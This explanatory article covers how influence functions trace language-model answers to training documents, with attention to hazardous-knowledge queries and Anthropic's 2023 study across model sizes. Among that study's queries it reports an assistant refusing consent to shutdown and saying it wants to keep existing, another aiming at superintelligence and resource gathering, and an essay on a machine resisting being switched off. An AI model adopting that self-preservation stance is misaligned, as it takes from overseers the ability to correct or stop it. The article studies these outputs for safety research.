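# Shared Words and Shared Ideas in Influence Scores for Hazardous Queries

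## What an influence score measures and what it means for a text to be responsible

Training data attribution is the area of machine learning research that traces a trained model's behavior back to the data it learned from. A language model learns from a corpus of training documents, such as web pages, books and scientific papers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each successive token (a word or a piece of a word) in those documents becomes more probable. After training, researchers may want to know which documents made a particular answer probable. One standard tool for this is the influence function, a statistical technique from the 1970s that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017.

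If a model can answer a dangerous question about viruses, its developer would like to find the texts behind that ability and leave them out of the next training run. Influence functions give every document a score by which it can be ranked, but it is less clear what a high rank means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) found that the top-ranked documents for a small model tended to share words with the question, while those for a larger model more often shared its ideas. A document can resemble the question in either way without having taught the model the answer.

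A query, in this literature, is a prompt together with the answer whose probability a researcher wants to trace. A hazardous query is a question whose correct answer would show dangerous knowledge, or harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for it. A harmless stand-in is enough to work through the ideas. Take an exam question with four lettered options that asks what lets dried baker's yeast survive for months in its packet. The correct option is trehalose, a sugar that helps protect the cell's membranes and proteins while the water is gone. Suppose that four training documents rank high for this query:

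- Document A, an encyclopedia entry, states that trehalose helps dried baker's yeast survive.
- Document B is a bread recipe. It repeats "dried", "yeast" and "packet" and has nothing on how the cells stay alive.
- Document C explains how brine shrimp eggs and certain seeds survive drying, with sugars taking the place of water around their membranes. The words "yeast" and "trehalose" never occur in it.
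- Document D is a geography exam sheet with four lettered options under each question.

Document B has lexical overlap with the query, which means they share words, regardless of what either text means. Document C has abstract relevance, which means it shares a subject or idea with the query, but not necessarily any words. Document D shares surface form with the query, meaning features such as layout and answer format. Document A shares both words and an idea with the query.

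### The formula

A gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter of the model. Each entry is the rate at which some quantity rises when that parameter increases slightly. An influence score needs two of these lists. The query gradient, q, is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. The document gradient, d, is the gradient of the log-probability of the training document's own text, and it points in the direction in which a plain training step on that document would move the parameters. The score that Grosse and colleagues compute is, in this notation,

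score = qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ d

(They write it with the training loss, which is the negative of the log-probability, and so put a minus sign in front.)

Without the middle term, this is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if a small training step on the document would make the answer more probable, and negative if it would make the answer less probable. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that uses only this product, summed over copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

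The middle term corrects for curvature. G is a matrix that describes how sharply the model's predictions across the whole corpus change when the parameters move. Suppose a model has two parameters. One governs commas, which nearly every document depends on, and has a curvature of 20. The other matters only in texts about cells and has a curvature of 1. For a query gradient of (1, 1), a document with gradient (4, 0) has a plain dot product of 4, and a document with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing each entry by its curvature changes these scores to 0.2 and 1, so the second document now ranks higher. A push on the comma parameter counts for little because the rest of the corpus strongly constrains that parameter. Researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature (I is the identity matrix) to keep the results of the division from becoming huge where the curvature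 is close to zero.

Nobody can invert G exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so every practical method approximates it. Grosse and colleagues treat each layer separately and use only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) use nearly all the layers and rescale every gradient to the same length, so that a few documents with unusually large gradients do not appear at the top of every list. Different methods therefore give different estimates of influence and can rank the same corpus differently.

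### A slope, not a second training run

The score comes from a thought experiment in which one document gets an extra weight ε in the training objective, and the best parameters depend on ε. The influence formula is the rate of change at ε = 0. Multiplying this rate by 1/N predicts the effect of adding the document once to a corpus of N documents, and multiplying it by −1/N predicts the effect of removing it. The two predictions are equal and opposite because the estimate is linear, but the effects in real training may not be.

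The straight-line approximation works well for some models. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) gives the example of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best setting of the parameters. Influence functions should agree well there with leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting an example and training again. But a modern neural network has many parameter settings that fit the corpus about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the parameters settle. The 2022 paper found that influence functions for neural networks often match retraining poorly and are much closer to a more local measure, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the change in the finished model when one nudges it to fit the document better while penalizing changes in its parameters and in its predictions on the training data.

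A score is thus an estimate about models very close to the existing one. Grosse and colleagues accept this reading and expect their scores to miss large nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of a complex circuit inside the network. This matters for questions about abilities, because a textbook chapter that helped the model form a usable notion of a cell membrane early in training could have little effect on gradients taken at the end.

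### Why shared words and shared ideas both raise a score

The arithmetic of a single layer shows how both kinds of resemblance enter. A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of parameters W to give an output y = Wx. Let e be the error signal, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to y, which gives the change in the layer's output that would make the text more probable. Increasing the parameter in row i and column j of W changes output i in proportion to the input xⱼ, and output i affects the log-probability at the rate eᵢ, so the gradient for that parameter is eᵢxⱼ. The table of all these products is the outer product of e and x.

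Now take one token from the query, with input x and error signal e, and one token from a document, with x′ and e′. The dot product of their gradients is the sum of eᵢxⱼe′ᵢx′ⱼ over all rows and columns, and this sum splits into two factors:

dot product = (x · x′) × (e · e′)

The first factor is the similarity of the layer's inputs and the second is the similarity of the error signals. Pruthi and colleagues derived the identity to save computing time. A document token gets a large positive value when the layer represents it much as it represents the query token and the error signals would correct the layer's output in the same way for both. A whole text contributes one outer product per token, so the dot product for two texts is a sum over all pairs of tokens. The simplest curvature correction that Grosse and colleagues describe keeps the two factors and only reweights each similarity. EK-FAC,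 the refined version they use, does not separate as cleanly into two factors.

Whether the score reflects shared words or shared ideas depends on what the inputs represent. For example, a word layer might have four inputs that stand for "yeast", "dried", "seed" and "sugar". The query token and a token in the recipe B both have the input (2, 1, 0, 0), and a token in C has (0, 0, 2, 1). A topic layer might have two inputs, one for baking and one for survival without water. There the query token has (1, 3), the B token has (3, 0) and the C token has (0, 3). In both layers, the error signals are (2, 1) for the query, (1, 0) for B and (1, 1) for C.

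| Layer | Document | Input similarity | Error-signal similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | B (recipe) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Word layer | C (drying in other organisms) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Topic layer | B (recipe) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Topic layer | C (drying in other organisms) | 9 | 3 | 27 |

When the layers' scores are added together, C leads B by 27 to 16. If the word layer is given three times the weight, B leads by 36 to 27. If B's error signal were (−1, 0), its unweighted total would be −16, and a text that repeats the query's words would count as making the answer less probable. These numbers are invented. Real layers mix wording and subject, and the table doesn't explain why model size should matter.

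Real networks do show something like the word layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) computes influence only from the word-embedding layer, the table of numbers through which words enter a network. A text produces a gradient there only for the words it contains, so two texts can have a nonzero score only through words they share. A shared word's contribution still depends on context, because the error signal has passed back through every layer above. In sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, "not" contributed 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", whose pairs had the same label. It contributed −0.12 against "I do not hate burying myself in books", which had the opposite label, and −0.05 where it was part of the phrase "not only". The contribution of the markers that open and close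 every input also varied with context. It was 1.15 for two examples with closely related meanings but no other words in common, and −0.05 for an unrelated pair.

So shared words and shared ideas are already hard to separate at the lowest layer. Yeh and colleagues recommended the embedding layer over the last layer, arguing that large influences in later layers tend to cancel one another. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested newer and larger models and found the cancellation measure unreliable and the middle attention layers better. It compared layers by how well they detected harmful examples in noisy classification data, which is a different task from tracing a fact. Still, the disagreement suggests that the amount of lexical overlap among the top-ranked documents may depend partly on which layers the researcher kept.

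Surface form can affect the score in the same way. The exam sheet D has the same lettered options as the query, so some of its tokens will produce similar inputs, and both texts call for a single letter at the same place. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem: even with the usual curvature correction, documents that largely mimicked the task's template still ranked near the top. They then mixed gradients from the evaluation queries into the curvature matrix, which shrinks whatever the queries all have in common.

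Error signals can also lower the score of a relevant text, because a sentence contributes less to the score the better the model has learned it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that under the standard loss, the gradient at a token includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the finished model gives "trehalose" a probability of 0.99 at the decisive place in document A, the factor is 0.01, one-fiftieth of what it would be at a probability of 0.5.

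### Checking a ranking

Lexical overlap is easy to measure without any model. The usual formula is BM25, a standard of keyword search. It scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues use, the weight of a token that occurs in n of C documents is

weight = log( (C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 )

and a document's score is in effect the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains. In an invented corpus of a million documents, a word found in 200 of them has a weight of about 8.5, a word found in 5,000 has 5.3, and a word found in 900,000 has 0.1. Standard BM25 also gives some credit for repetition and corrects for length. Word order plays no part in either. Because the result is the same for every language model, BM25 makes a useful baseline: if an influence ranking closely resembles the BM25 ranking, the gradients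 may have added little to a keyword search. Abstract relevance has no such formula, and somebody has to judge it.

Word overlap alone does not show whether a text mattered. Researchers can test this more directly by retraining without selected texts and measuring what the new model has lost. Yeh and colleagues did this with a small classifier of toxic comments. For each of 40 test comments, they deleted the 10 top-ranked examples out of 50,000, then the top 20, and so on up to 100. They retrained ten times at each step to average out random variation, which took 4,000 training runs for each scoring method. One method was little more than keyword similarity combined with a term for the loss. Deleting the examples it ranked highest lowered the model's output for the correct label by 0.067 on average, compared with 0.013 for an influence score taken from the last layer. On the sentence pairs,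 where one "not" can reverse the label, deleting the keyword method's choices had almost no effect. A text that matches mainly on shared words may therefore still have mattered, because in some tasks the model learns mostly from the words.

Removing a large share of all biology text would probably hurt a model's performance on biology whatever the ranking had flagged, so a drop in performance after deletion needs a comparison. A matched control is a comparison set that resembles the flagged text in topic, wording or size but was not flagged. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared removing the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens in a biosecurity training set with removing a random tenth. That control matches the flagged text in size but not in topic or wording, so it leaves open whether removing another selection of similar biology text would have worked as well.

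Researchers often use the linear datamodeling score, defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), to test a whole set of scores rather than just the top of the list. They draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, train a model on each, and record its output for the query. They then predict each output by adding up the scores of the documents in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. Suppose documents A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 2. The predictions for the subsets AB, BC and AC are 4, 3 and 5. If the retrained models give the answer probabilities of 30%, 10% and 40%, the two orders match and the result is 1. Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500, which rules the method out for pretraining a large model.

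Measuring influence with random subsets of the corpus can miss the combined effect of documents that state the same fact. If 400 documents state it, a random half of the corpus will still contain about 200 of them, so random subsets almost never show what happens when all 400 are removed.

### The benchmark behind many hazardous queries

Much of the experimental work on hazardous queries draws on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants and described it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in another version.

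The questions are proxies by design, since publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into levels of hazard, from general biology to instructions for a weapon, and write their questions about the levels in between, which cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge. They interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge misuse would require, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed for a weapon. When a researcher traces a WMDP answer back to the corpus, the top-ranked documents are therefore at best sources of proxy knowledge, and many may be ordinary science. Every question also has the same four-option form, which can raise the influence scores of texts like document D.

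### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who call a training document responsible for an answer may mean that the document states the answer. A reader can check this by comparing the document with the question, without using the language model under study. Chang and colleagues automate the check with a separate model that classifies whether a passage entails the fact.

Others call a document responsible if it raises the answer's probability. An influence score estimates this effect, and Chang and colleagues also measure it directly by training the finished model for a single step on one retrieved document and recording how the answer's probability changes. The result describes how the document affects a model that has already learned nearly everything it will learn. Pruthi and colleagues observe that one can legitimately compute their score for a text that was never in the training data.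 Such a text might raise the probability of "trehalose" considerably, but it cannot have contributed to what the model has already learned.

In a stricter sense, a document is responsible for an ability if removing that document alone lowers the ability. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of several near copies is likely to have no effect, even though the copies are influential together. By this standard, there may be no single document responsible for a widely repeated fact, though there may be one for a fact that appears only once.

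The meaning of "responsible" closest to a developer's purpose is that removing the document together with others like it lowers the model's ability. Influence scores can measure this only if the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time, an assumption that Quirke and colleagues state explicitly. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted and actual group effects correlated surprisingly well across a range of real datasets, even where the errors were large, but their theory indicates that the correlation need not hold in general. The sum can be wrong when documents are redundant. Suppose 400 documents state the answer. Deleting any one of them lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.8999, and deleting all 400 lowers it to 0.20. Adding up the single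 effects predicts a fall of 0.04, but the actual fall is 0.70.

"Others like it" also needs a rule, because the rule determines which effects the test can detect. A keyword search starting from document A would collect texts that mention yeast, including recipes such as B. Grouping by subject would put A with C and leave out the recipes. Grouping by layout would leave out A and collect exam sheets like D from every school subject. Each rule gives a different set of documents to remove, so a retraining test on one set cannot substitute for a test on another.

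## The Anthropic study of models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters

The claim that larger models draw on shared ideas more than on shared words goes back to an Anthropic study by Grosse and colleagues. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic's summary for general readers, states the claim in its broadest form: "the patterns of generalization become more abstract with model scale". According to the summary, if a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training data, the top-ranked documents for an answer should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Documents that share only a theme with the answer would suggest that the model has learned higher-level concepts.

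This did not hold consistently across the kinds of query in the study. If it had, most of a large model's top-ranked documents would at least be about the right subject, which would help anyone tracing a hazardous answer.

### How the study ranked documents

Grosse and colleagues used four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries came from conversations with an AI assistant that Anthropic had made by further training a model larger than all four. For these queries, they asked which training documents would make the assistant's reply to the user's prompt more probable in each of the four models. The results therefore bear on how a pretrained model could learn to produce such a reply, but not on why the finished assistant preferred it to other replies.

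A training document in this study is a sequence of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Some sequences combine unrelated texts. For example, one that ranked high for a question about *The Lord of the Rings* contains both a retelling of the story and a passage on the lakes and rivers of India.

Scoring a sequence requires its gradient, and computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword filter as a shortcut. For each query, they kept the 10,000 sequences with the best scores under their variant of BM25 and computed influence only for those. They came to distrust this method because, if two queries had different top-ranked documents, the difference could come from the filter rather than the model. Worse, the filter removes documents that share only an idea with the query, so it cannot show whether such documents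 matter. They kept it mainly for finding memorized passages, since a copied passage shares words with its source.

For the other questions, the researchers scanned unfiltered text. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory together, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all the queries. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million sequences would find ten that scored as high as the filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or roughly 5 billion tokens, which is a fraction of the corpus.

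The study used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) for the curvature correction. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC starts from two much smaller matrices, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how its error signals vary together. These matrices determine a set of directions in parameter space. EK-FAC then estimates the curvature along each direction and divides by it, as in the earlier example of the comma parameter. It stores only about 3 million numbers for such a layer.

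The scores cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out the word-embedding table and the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Only shared words can contribute to scores from the embedding table, so leaving it out may reduce lexical overlap in the rankings.

Grosse and colleagues also excluded sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They measured sparsity as the square root of the sum of the squared token scores, divided by the sum of the absolute scores. This equals 1 if a single token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens carry it equally and 0.58 if three do. They excluded sequences above 2/3. They could not tell whether the very sparse results reflected real influence or errors in the algorithm. If the influence is real, the cutoff may have removed some of the purest cases of word matching,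 in large models as well as small ones.

### Queries that fit the claim

In the shutdown query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it wants to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential documents all share short strings of tokens with the query but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. In one, the writer says an Israeli coalition government has no right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document is a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal regrets that the crew cannot stay, and the second describes a man close to death in a desert.

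The rest of the large model's top ten is less uniform. It includes a list of stock chatbot replies about emotions and a story about a home assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good. But a passage about aliens deciding the fate of humanity contains the phrase "continue existing", which also appears in the small model's list. Another document is about a truck dealer who never got paid and has no obvious connection to the query.

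Grosse and colleagues show one document per model for most other queries. The scores are theirs:

| Query | Document shown for 810 million parameters | Document shown for 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trade: a deal between two modules of an AI | Comment on misinformation with the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Discussion of how to set a cleaning robot's objectives (0.126) |
| Parody: a deliberately false answer about Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback (2.570) | Satire in which Scottish villages negotiate their own Brexit terms (0.096) |
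| Math_clips: a word problem about selling clips | Lawsuit over clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | Arithmetic on the average number of friends in a group (0.081) |
| Binary_search: a search program with one-letter variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search in another programming language (0.015) |

A score of 1 means one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, which multiplies the reply's probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.681 nearly doubles the probability, and 0.126 raises it by about 13%. The large model's scores are lower in every row, even though its documents look more relevant, so scores can't be used to compare relevance across models.

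The parody query is the best documented because the paper describes the top 50 documents for both model sizes. The reply is a comic account of Justin Bieber's time in office, with Nickelback as the official government band and "ball-in-a-cup" as the national sport. The small model's top 50 all contain keywords like these but have no deeper connection to the query. The large model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters.

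The two technical queries need more caution. For math_clips, Grosse and colleagues skipped five of the small model's documents, which only repeat tokens such as "add". For the large model, they show the second-ranked document; the first is a worked trigonometry problem. The query is a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to her friends, so the large model's passage about counting friends shares a word with it as well as arithmetic. For binary_search, they chose the large model's third-ranked document as an interesting case. The two documents ranked above it are also code but do something else, and the small model's top 100 documents also include real code.

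The translation test depends less on which documents the paper displays. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten top-ranked English documents for the shutdown query and for the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English documents against the translations. In the smallest model, the documents had almost no influence on the translated queries, and their influence grew gradually with model size. Shared words can hardly explain this, since English text shares almost no words with a Korean query. The water query also shows that the trend is not confined to role-play and satire. However, the test covers only two queries, with ten documents per query at each model size.

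### Simple facts, quotations and physics

The paper also reports exceptions to the trend. For simple factual queries, the top 100 documents often contain the information needed to complete the statement, regardless of model size. One query is a statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index. The document shown for the smallest model, with a score of 0.122, is a textbook-like passage that describes this index as the most common measure of inflation. The document shown for the largest model, with a score of 0.055, is a set of economics quiz questions and notes containing much the same information. Both resemble document A in the yeast example, which shares words and an idea with its query.

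Grosse and colleagues also tested six famous quotations to check that their method could detect memorization. For all four models, the top 100 documents contained near-identical passages, but the scores of these matches varied widely. In the largest model, a text containing the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while a book review that opens with Tolstoy's line about happy families scored 0.009. So a document with a low score may still contain the answer word for word.

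The paper's appendix gives a less selective view. Workers from the company Surge AI read the top six documents for seven queries and described how each related to its query. These lists include the very sparse results and cover every model except the one with 22 billion parameters. The workers found a majority of the documents relevant. A count based on their descriptions of six of the queries shows how many of the top six documents contained the matter in the second column:

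| Query | Matter in the document | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | Tolkien's story | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| How inflation is measured | The Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The first US president | George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A bullet's path without gravity or air | Some physics | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | A calculation or math problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
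| The deal between AI modules (trade) | Artificial intelligence | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The counts do not rise steadily with model size, though six documents make a small sample and some of the descriptions are loose. The inflation query fits the claim well. For the first president, the smallest model's list looks better than the largest model's, which begins with an article about *Doctor Who* that mentions the first of a series of television specials. On the bullet query, the only one about physics, the smallest and largest models do equally well, and one of the smallest model's documents contains the question in the same words. The 6.4-billion-parameter list includes two texts about rowing machines, and the worker who read one of them could connect it to the query only through words such as "air resistance".

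Some of the stray results are scientific texts. For the inflation query, the 6.4-billion-parameter model's second-ranked document was a set of NASA technical reports on the inflation of lava flows. For the trade query, its second-ranked document described types of herpes virus and the diseases they cause. That document scored 0.602, but the worker found no connection to the query. If the same text had appeared in the list for a virology question, a reader could easily have taken it for a source of the model's knowledge.

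High scores can also be plainly wrong. The smallest model's top document for the babysitting problem was about a German politician and scored 9.924. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the worked solution by about 20,000. The other five documents were mostly or entirely program code. The worker could suggest only the dollar signs as a link for one of them.

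A hazardous question that asks for a single fact, such as which receptor a virus binds to, resembles the inflation query more than the shutdown query. Its most influential documents would probably share both its words and its content at any model size. Technical vocabulary makes this more likely, because a text can hardly state which sugar protects dried yeast without naming the sugar. Shared words would then be no reason to dismiss a document or, as the lava flows show, to trust it. A question that takes several steps of reasoning would be closer to math_clips. If the corpus included a web page containing the benchmark question, the question's top-ranked documents should look like those for the famous quotations. None of the study's queries has lettered options, so the results don't show how much a shared answer format would add.

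### Middle layers and outer layers

A document's total score is the sum of its scores for the individual layers. Grosse and colleagues averaged the layer scores over the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries in the largest model and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the network. It was less even for individual queries. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for math, programming and translation. For role-playing queries such as shutdown, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some above and below. Results for the smallest model were similar but less consistent, with no clear pattern for math and code.

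The researchers then took the 10,000 top-ranked documents from the full scan for two queries and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, the assistant says it aims to become superintelligent and gather resources to "survive and thrive". The top document for the upper layers was a management text about organizations that survive and thrive. For the lower layers, it was a text on fake video that contains the word "superintelligent". For the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a machine with a fixed purpose would resist being switched off.

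For the inflation query, the top documents for the lower and upper layers both contain the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top document for the middle layers is the most abstract of the three and the only one that does not give the answer. It surveys economic indicators such as consumer confidence and house prices but never mentions the index. This suggests that for a factual question, a more abstract match may be less likely to be the source of the answer. It could still have helped the model learn the general subject, but the ranking alone cannot show this.

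These results come from one model and a few displayed documents, and other evidence suggests that the division between layers is less clean. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and Subramani (2026) found that lexical overlap affects models' internal representations of text at every depth, and that the signals for wording and meaning both weaken in a middle region. They studied representations rather than influence scores, so their findings do not directly contradict the rankings. The findings do make it risky to assume that a score from the middle layers is free of word matching.

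### Texts that give the answer first

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top-ranked documents for the first-president query nearly always mention the office before the name. To test whether order mattered, they wrote training texts about fictional things and measured their influence. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". Texts that put the office first and the name second had high influence, even when heavily reworded. Changes to the meaning lowered the influence, and deleting the name brought it close to zero.

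Putting the name first also reduced the influence sharply. Deleting the office from the reversed text did not change the remaining influence, which therefore seems to have come only from the string "Zorald Pfaff", not from the fact about him. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result. The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, the 100 most influential documents mostly have English followed by Mandarin, and swapping the two languages generally cut their influence by a factor of ten or more. In the paper's example, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, and a version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020.

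As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that a model processes a phrase it reads from the lower layers upward, but works out the exact words of a phrase it predicts in the upper layers. A text that begins with George Washington trains the lower layers to represent the name and the upper layers to predict the office. The query requires the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict the name, and the layers do not share parameters.

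Influence scores can therefore miss a relevant text. The sentence "Trehalose is the sugar that lets dried yeast survive" answers the yeast question, but it names trehalose before the yeast. It might receive almost no influence for a question that mentions the yeast first. A keyword search with BM25 would not have this problem, because BM25 ignores word order. Scientific writing often puts the answer first, as when an encyclopedia entry names a toxin and then lists its effects. A developer who removed only the documents ranked highest by influence could leave such entries in the corpus.

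The low score is correct if training on the answer-first sentence does not help a model answer the yeast question. But Grosse and colleagues point out that they measured influence scores, not the effects of full training. Models might still learn to use a fact stated in one order when asked for it in the other, through nonlinear processes that the scores miss.

### From displayed examples to a general claim

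Most of the evidence for growing abstraction consists of documents that Grosse and colleagues selected for display, usually for the smallest and largest models only. They explain their choices and normally show the first document that passes the sparsity rule. Readers can't calculate from these examples how often a large model's top-ranked documents share an idea with the query, or how much lexical overlap falls with each step in size. The paper's keyword filter measures lexical overlap with a variant of BM25, but the paper does not report average overlap by model size.

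In the study's one count of shared keywords, Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 sequences for the inflation query with the 810-million-parameter model, once with EK-FAC and once with the plain dot product of the gradients. Of the top 50 documents, 36 contained "Consumer Price Index", "measure" or "inflation" under EK-FAC, compared with 10 under the dot product. The other documents in the dot product's top 50 were mostly unrelated to the query, so EK-FAC's additional keyword matches were an improvement here. The choice of method can therefore greatly change the amount of lexical overlap, even with the same model.

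Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, systematically measured word overlap in far smaller models of about 67 million parameters. They looked for the training sentences that support 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they excluded sentences that display the construction itself and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. The average BM25 score of these sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences matched for length and word frequency. Retraining without the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without the matched random ones. It also lowered accuracy more than retraining without the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores.

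So a model less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's smallest can have influential documents that share few words with the query, and retraining confirmed that these documents mattered. This doesn't directly contradict the Anthropic study. Grammar is less tied to particular words than a fact or a conversation is. Dai and colleagues also combined hundreds of sentence pairs into each query, which keeps any one pair's wording from dominating, and they looked at 60,000 sentences, while the Anthropic paper describes the top 10, 20 or 50. Still, their result shows that small models' scores don't always reflect only shared words.

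Later researchers disagree about what the Anthropic study found. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the observation that surface features drive influence scores more than meaning does, which fits the Anthropic study's small models better than its large ones. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues also ran their own controlled test on GPT-2-type models. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences that contained it and another with all of those sentences removed, to confirm that the property was learned from them. They then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the property, and the kind of relevance varied with the property, the model's scale and the method.

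Differences in ability may explain part of the trend. The replies in the shutdown, trade and parody queries came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, and a model with 810 million parameters would seldom write anything like them. For such a model, the highest-scoring documents are those that would make an unlikely text slightly more likely, and documents that share its phrases may do this best. Grosse and colleagues similarly attribute the small model's unclear layer pattern for math and code to its weaker grasp of those subjects. Ability would also explain the results for simple facts, which even the small model can probably complete. If so, the scores for a hazardous query depend on whether the model can answer it, and only indirectly on its number of parameters. The study did not test this by comparing models of different sizes on questions that all of them answer correctly.

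The trend also concerns which documents rank high, so it doesn't show that a change in the training data would affect large and small models differently. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that such changes have consistent effects across model sizes.

No query in the study concerned hazardous science. The paper lists 29 queries, and only two are about natural science, one on the composition of water and one on the flight of a bullet. Its closing discussion mentions the life sciences as a field where tracing outputs to training data could be especially useful, because capable models in that field might help malicious actors, but leaves this to future work.

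No single document contributed much. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a document with a score above 1. A 100-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −69, so a document with a score of 0.1 accounts for very little of it. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the replies they examined drew on a great many documents. Removing the top-ranked document, or the top ten, would probably change the model's ability very little.

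Influence was still uneven. For the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For shutdown and two other queries, the fitted curve was so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation was infinite. With such a distribution, larger searches can be expected to keep finding higher scores, and Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed documents more influential than any they show. "Top-ranked" here means among the roughly 10 million sequences they searched.

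They also checked the scores' accuracy only against the proximal Bregman response function, the local measure described earlier. On the 810-million-parameter model, with five queries and 500 training sequences, EK-FAC tracked this measure better than the plain dot product did and about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not retrain any model without its top-ranked documents, because they thought retraining would take too much compute and was a poor match for what influence functions estimate. They did not repeat the check on the 52-billion-parameter model, which supplied most of the examples of abstract influence and whose curvature matrix they had to simplify further to save memory.

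## Documents behind factual answers and documents behind reasoning

The Anthropic study had only a few queries about simple facts and a few about math. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared the two kinds directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They found that the answer to a factual question often appears in its top-ranked documents, but the answer to a simple math problem almost never does. The documents that rank high for math tend to show how to solve problems of the same type.

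A dangerous capability may require both specific facts and general methods, so the texts behind it may be of both kinds.

### How the study compared facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues used two models from the company Cohere that were trained on the same data, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 35 billion (35B). Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 math questions. The 7B model solved two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model answered the same slope questions and solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose math tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time and factual questions that it got right about half the time.

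Each query was the question plus the model's own reply, including any worked steps. A model's lack of ability is therefore less likely to explain odd rankings here than in the Anthropic study.

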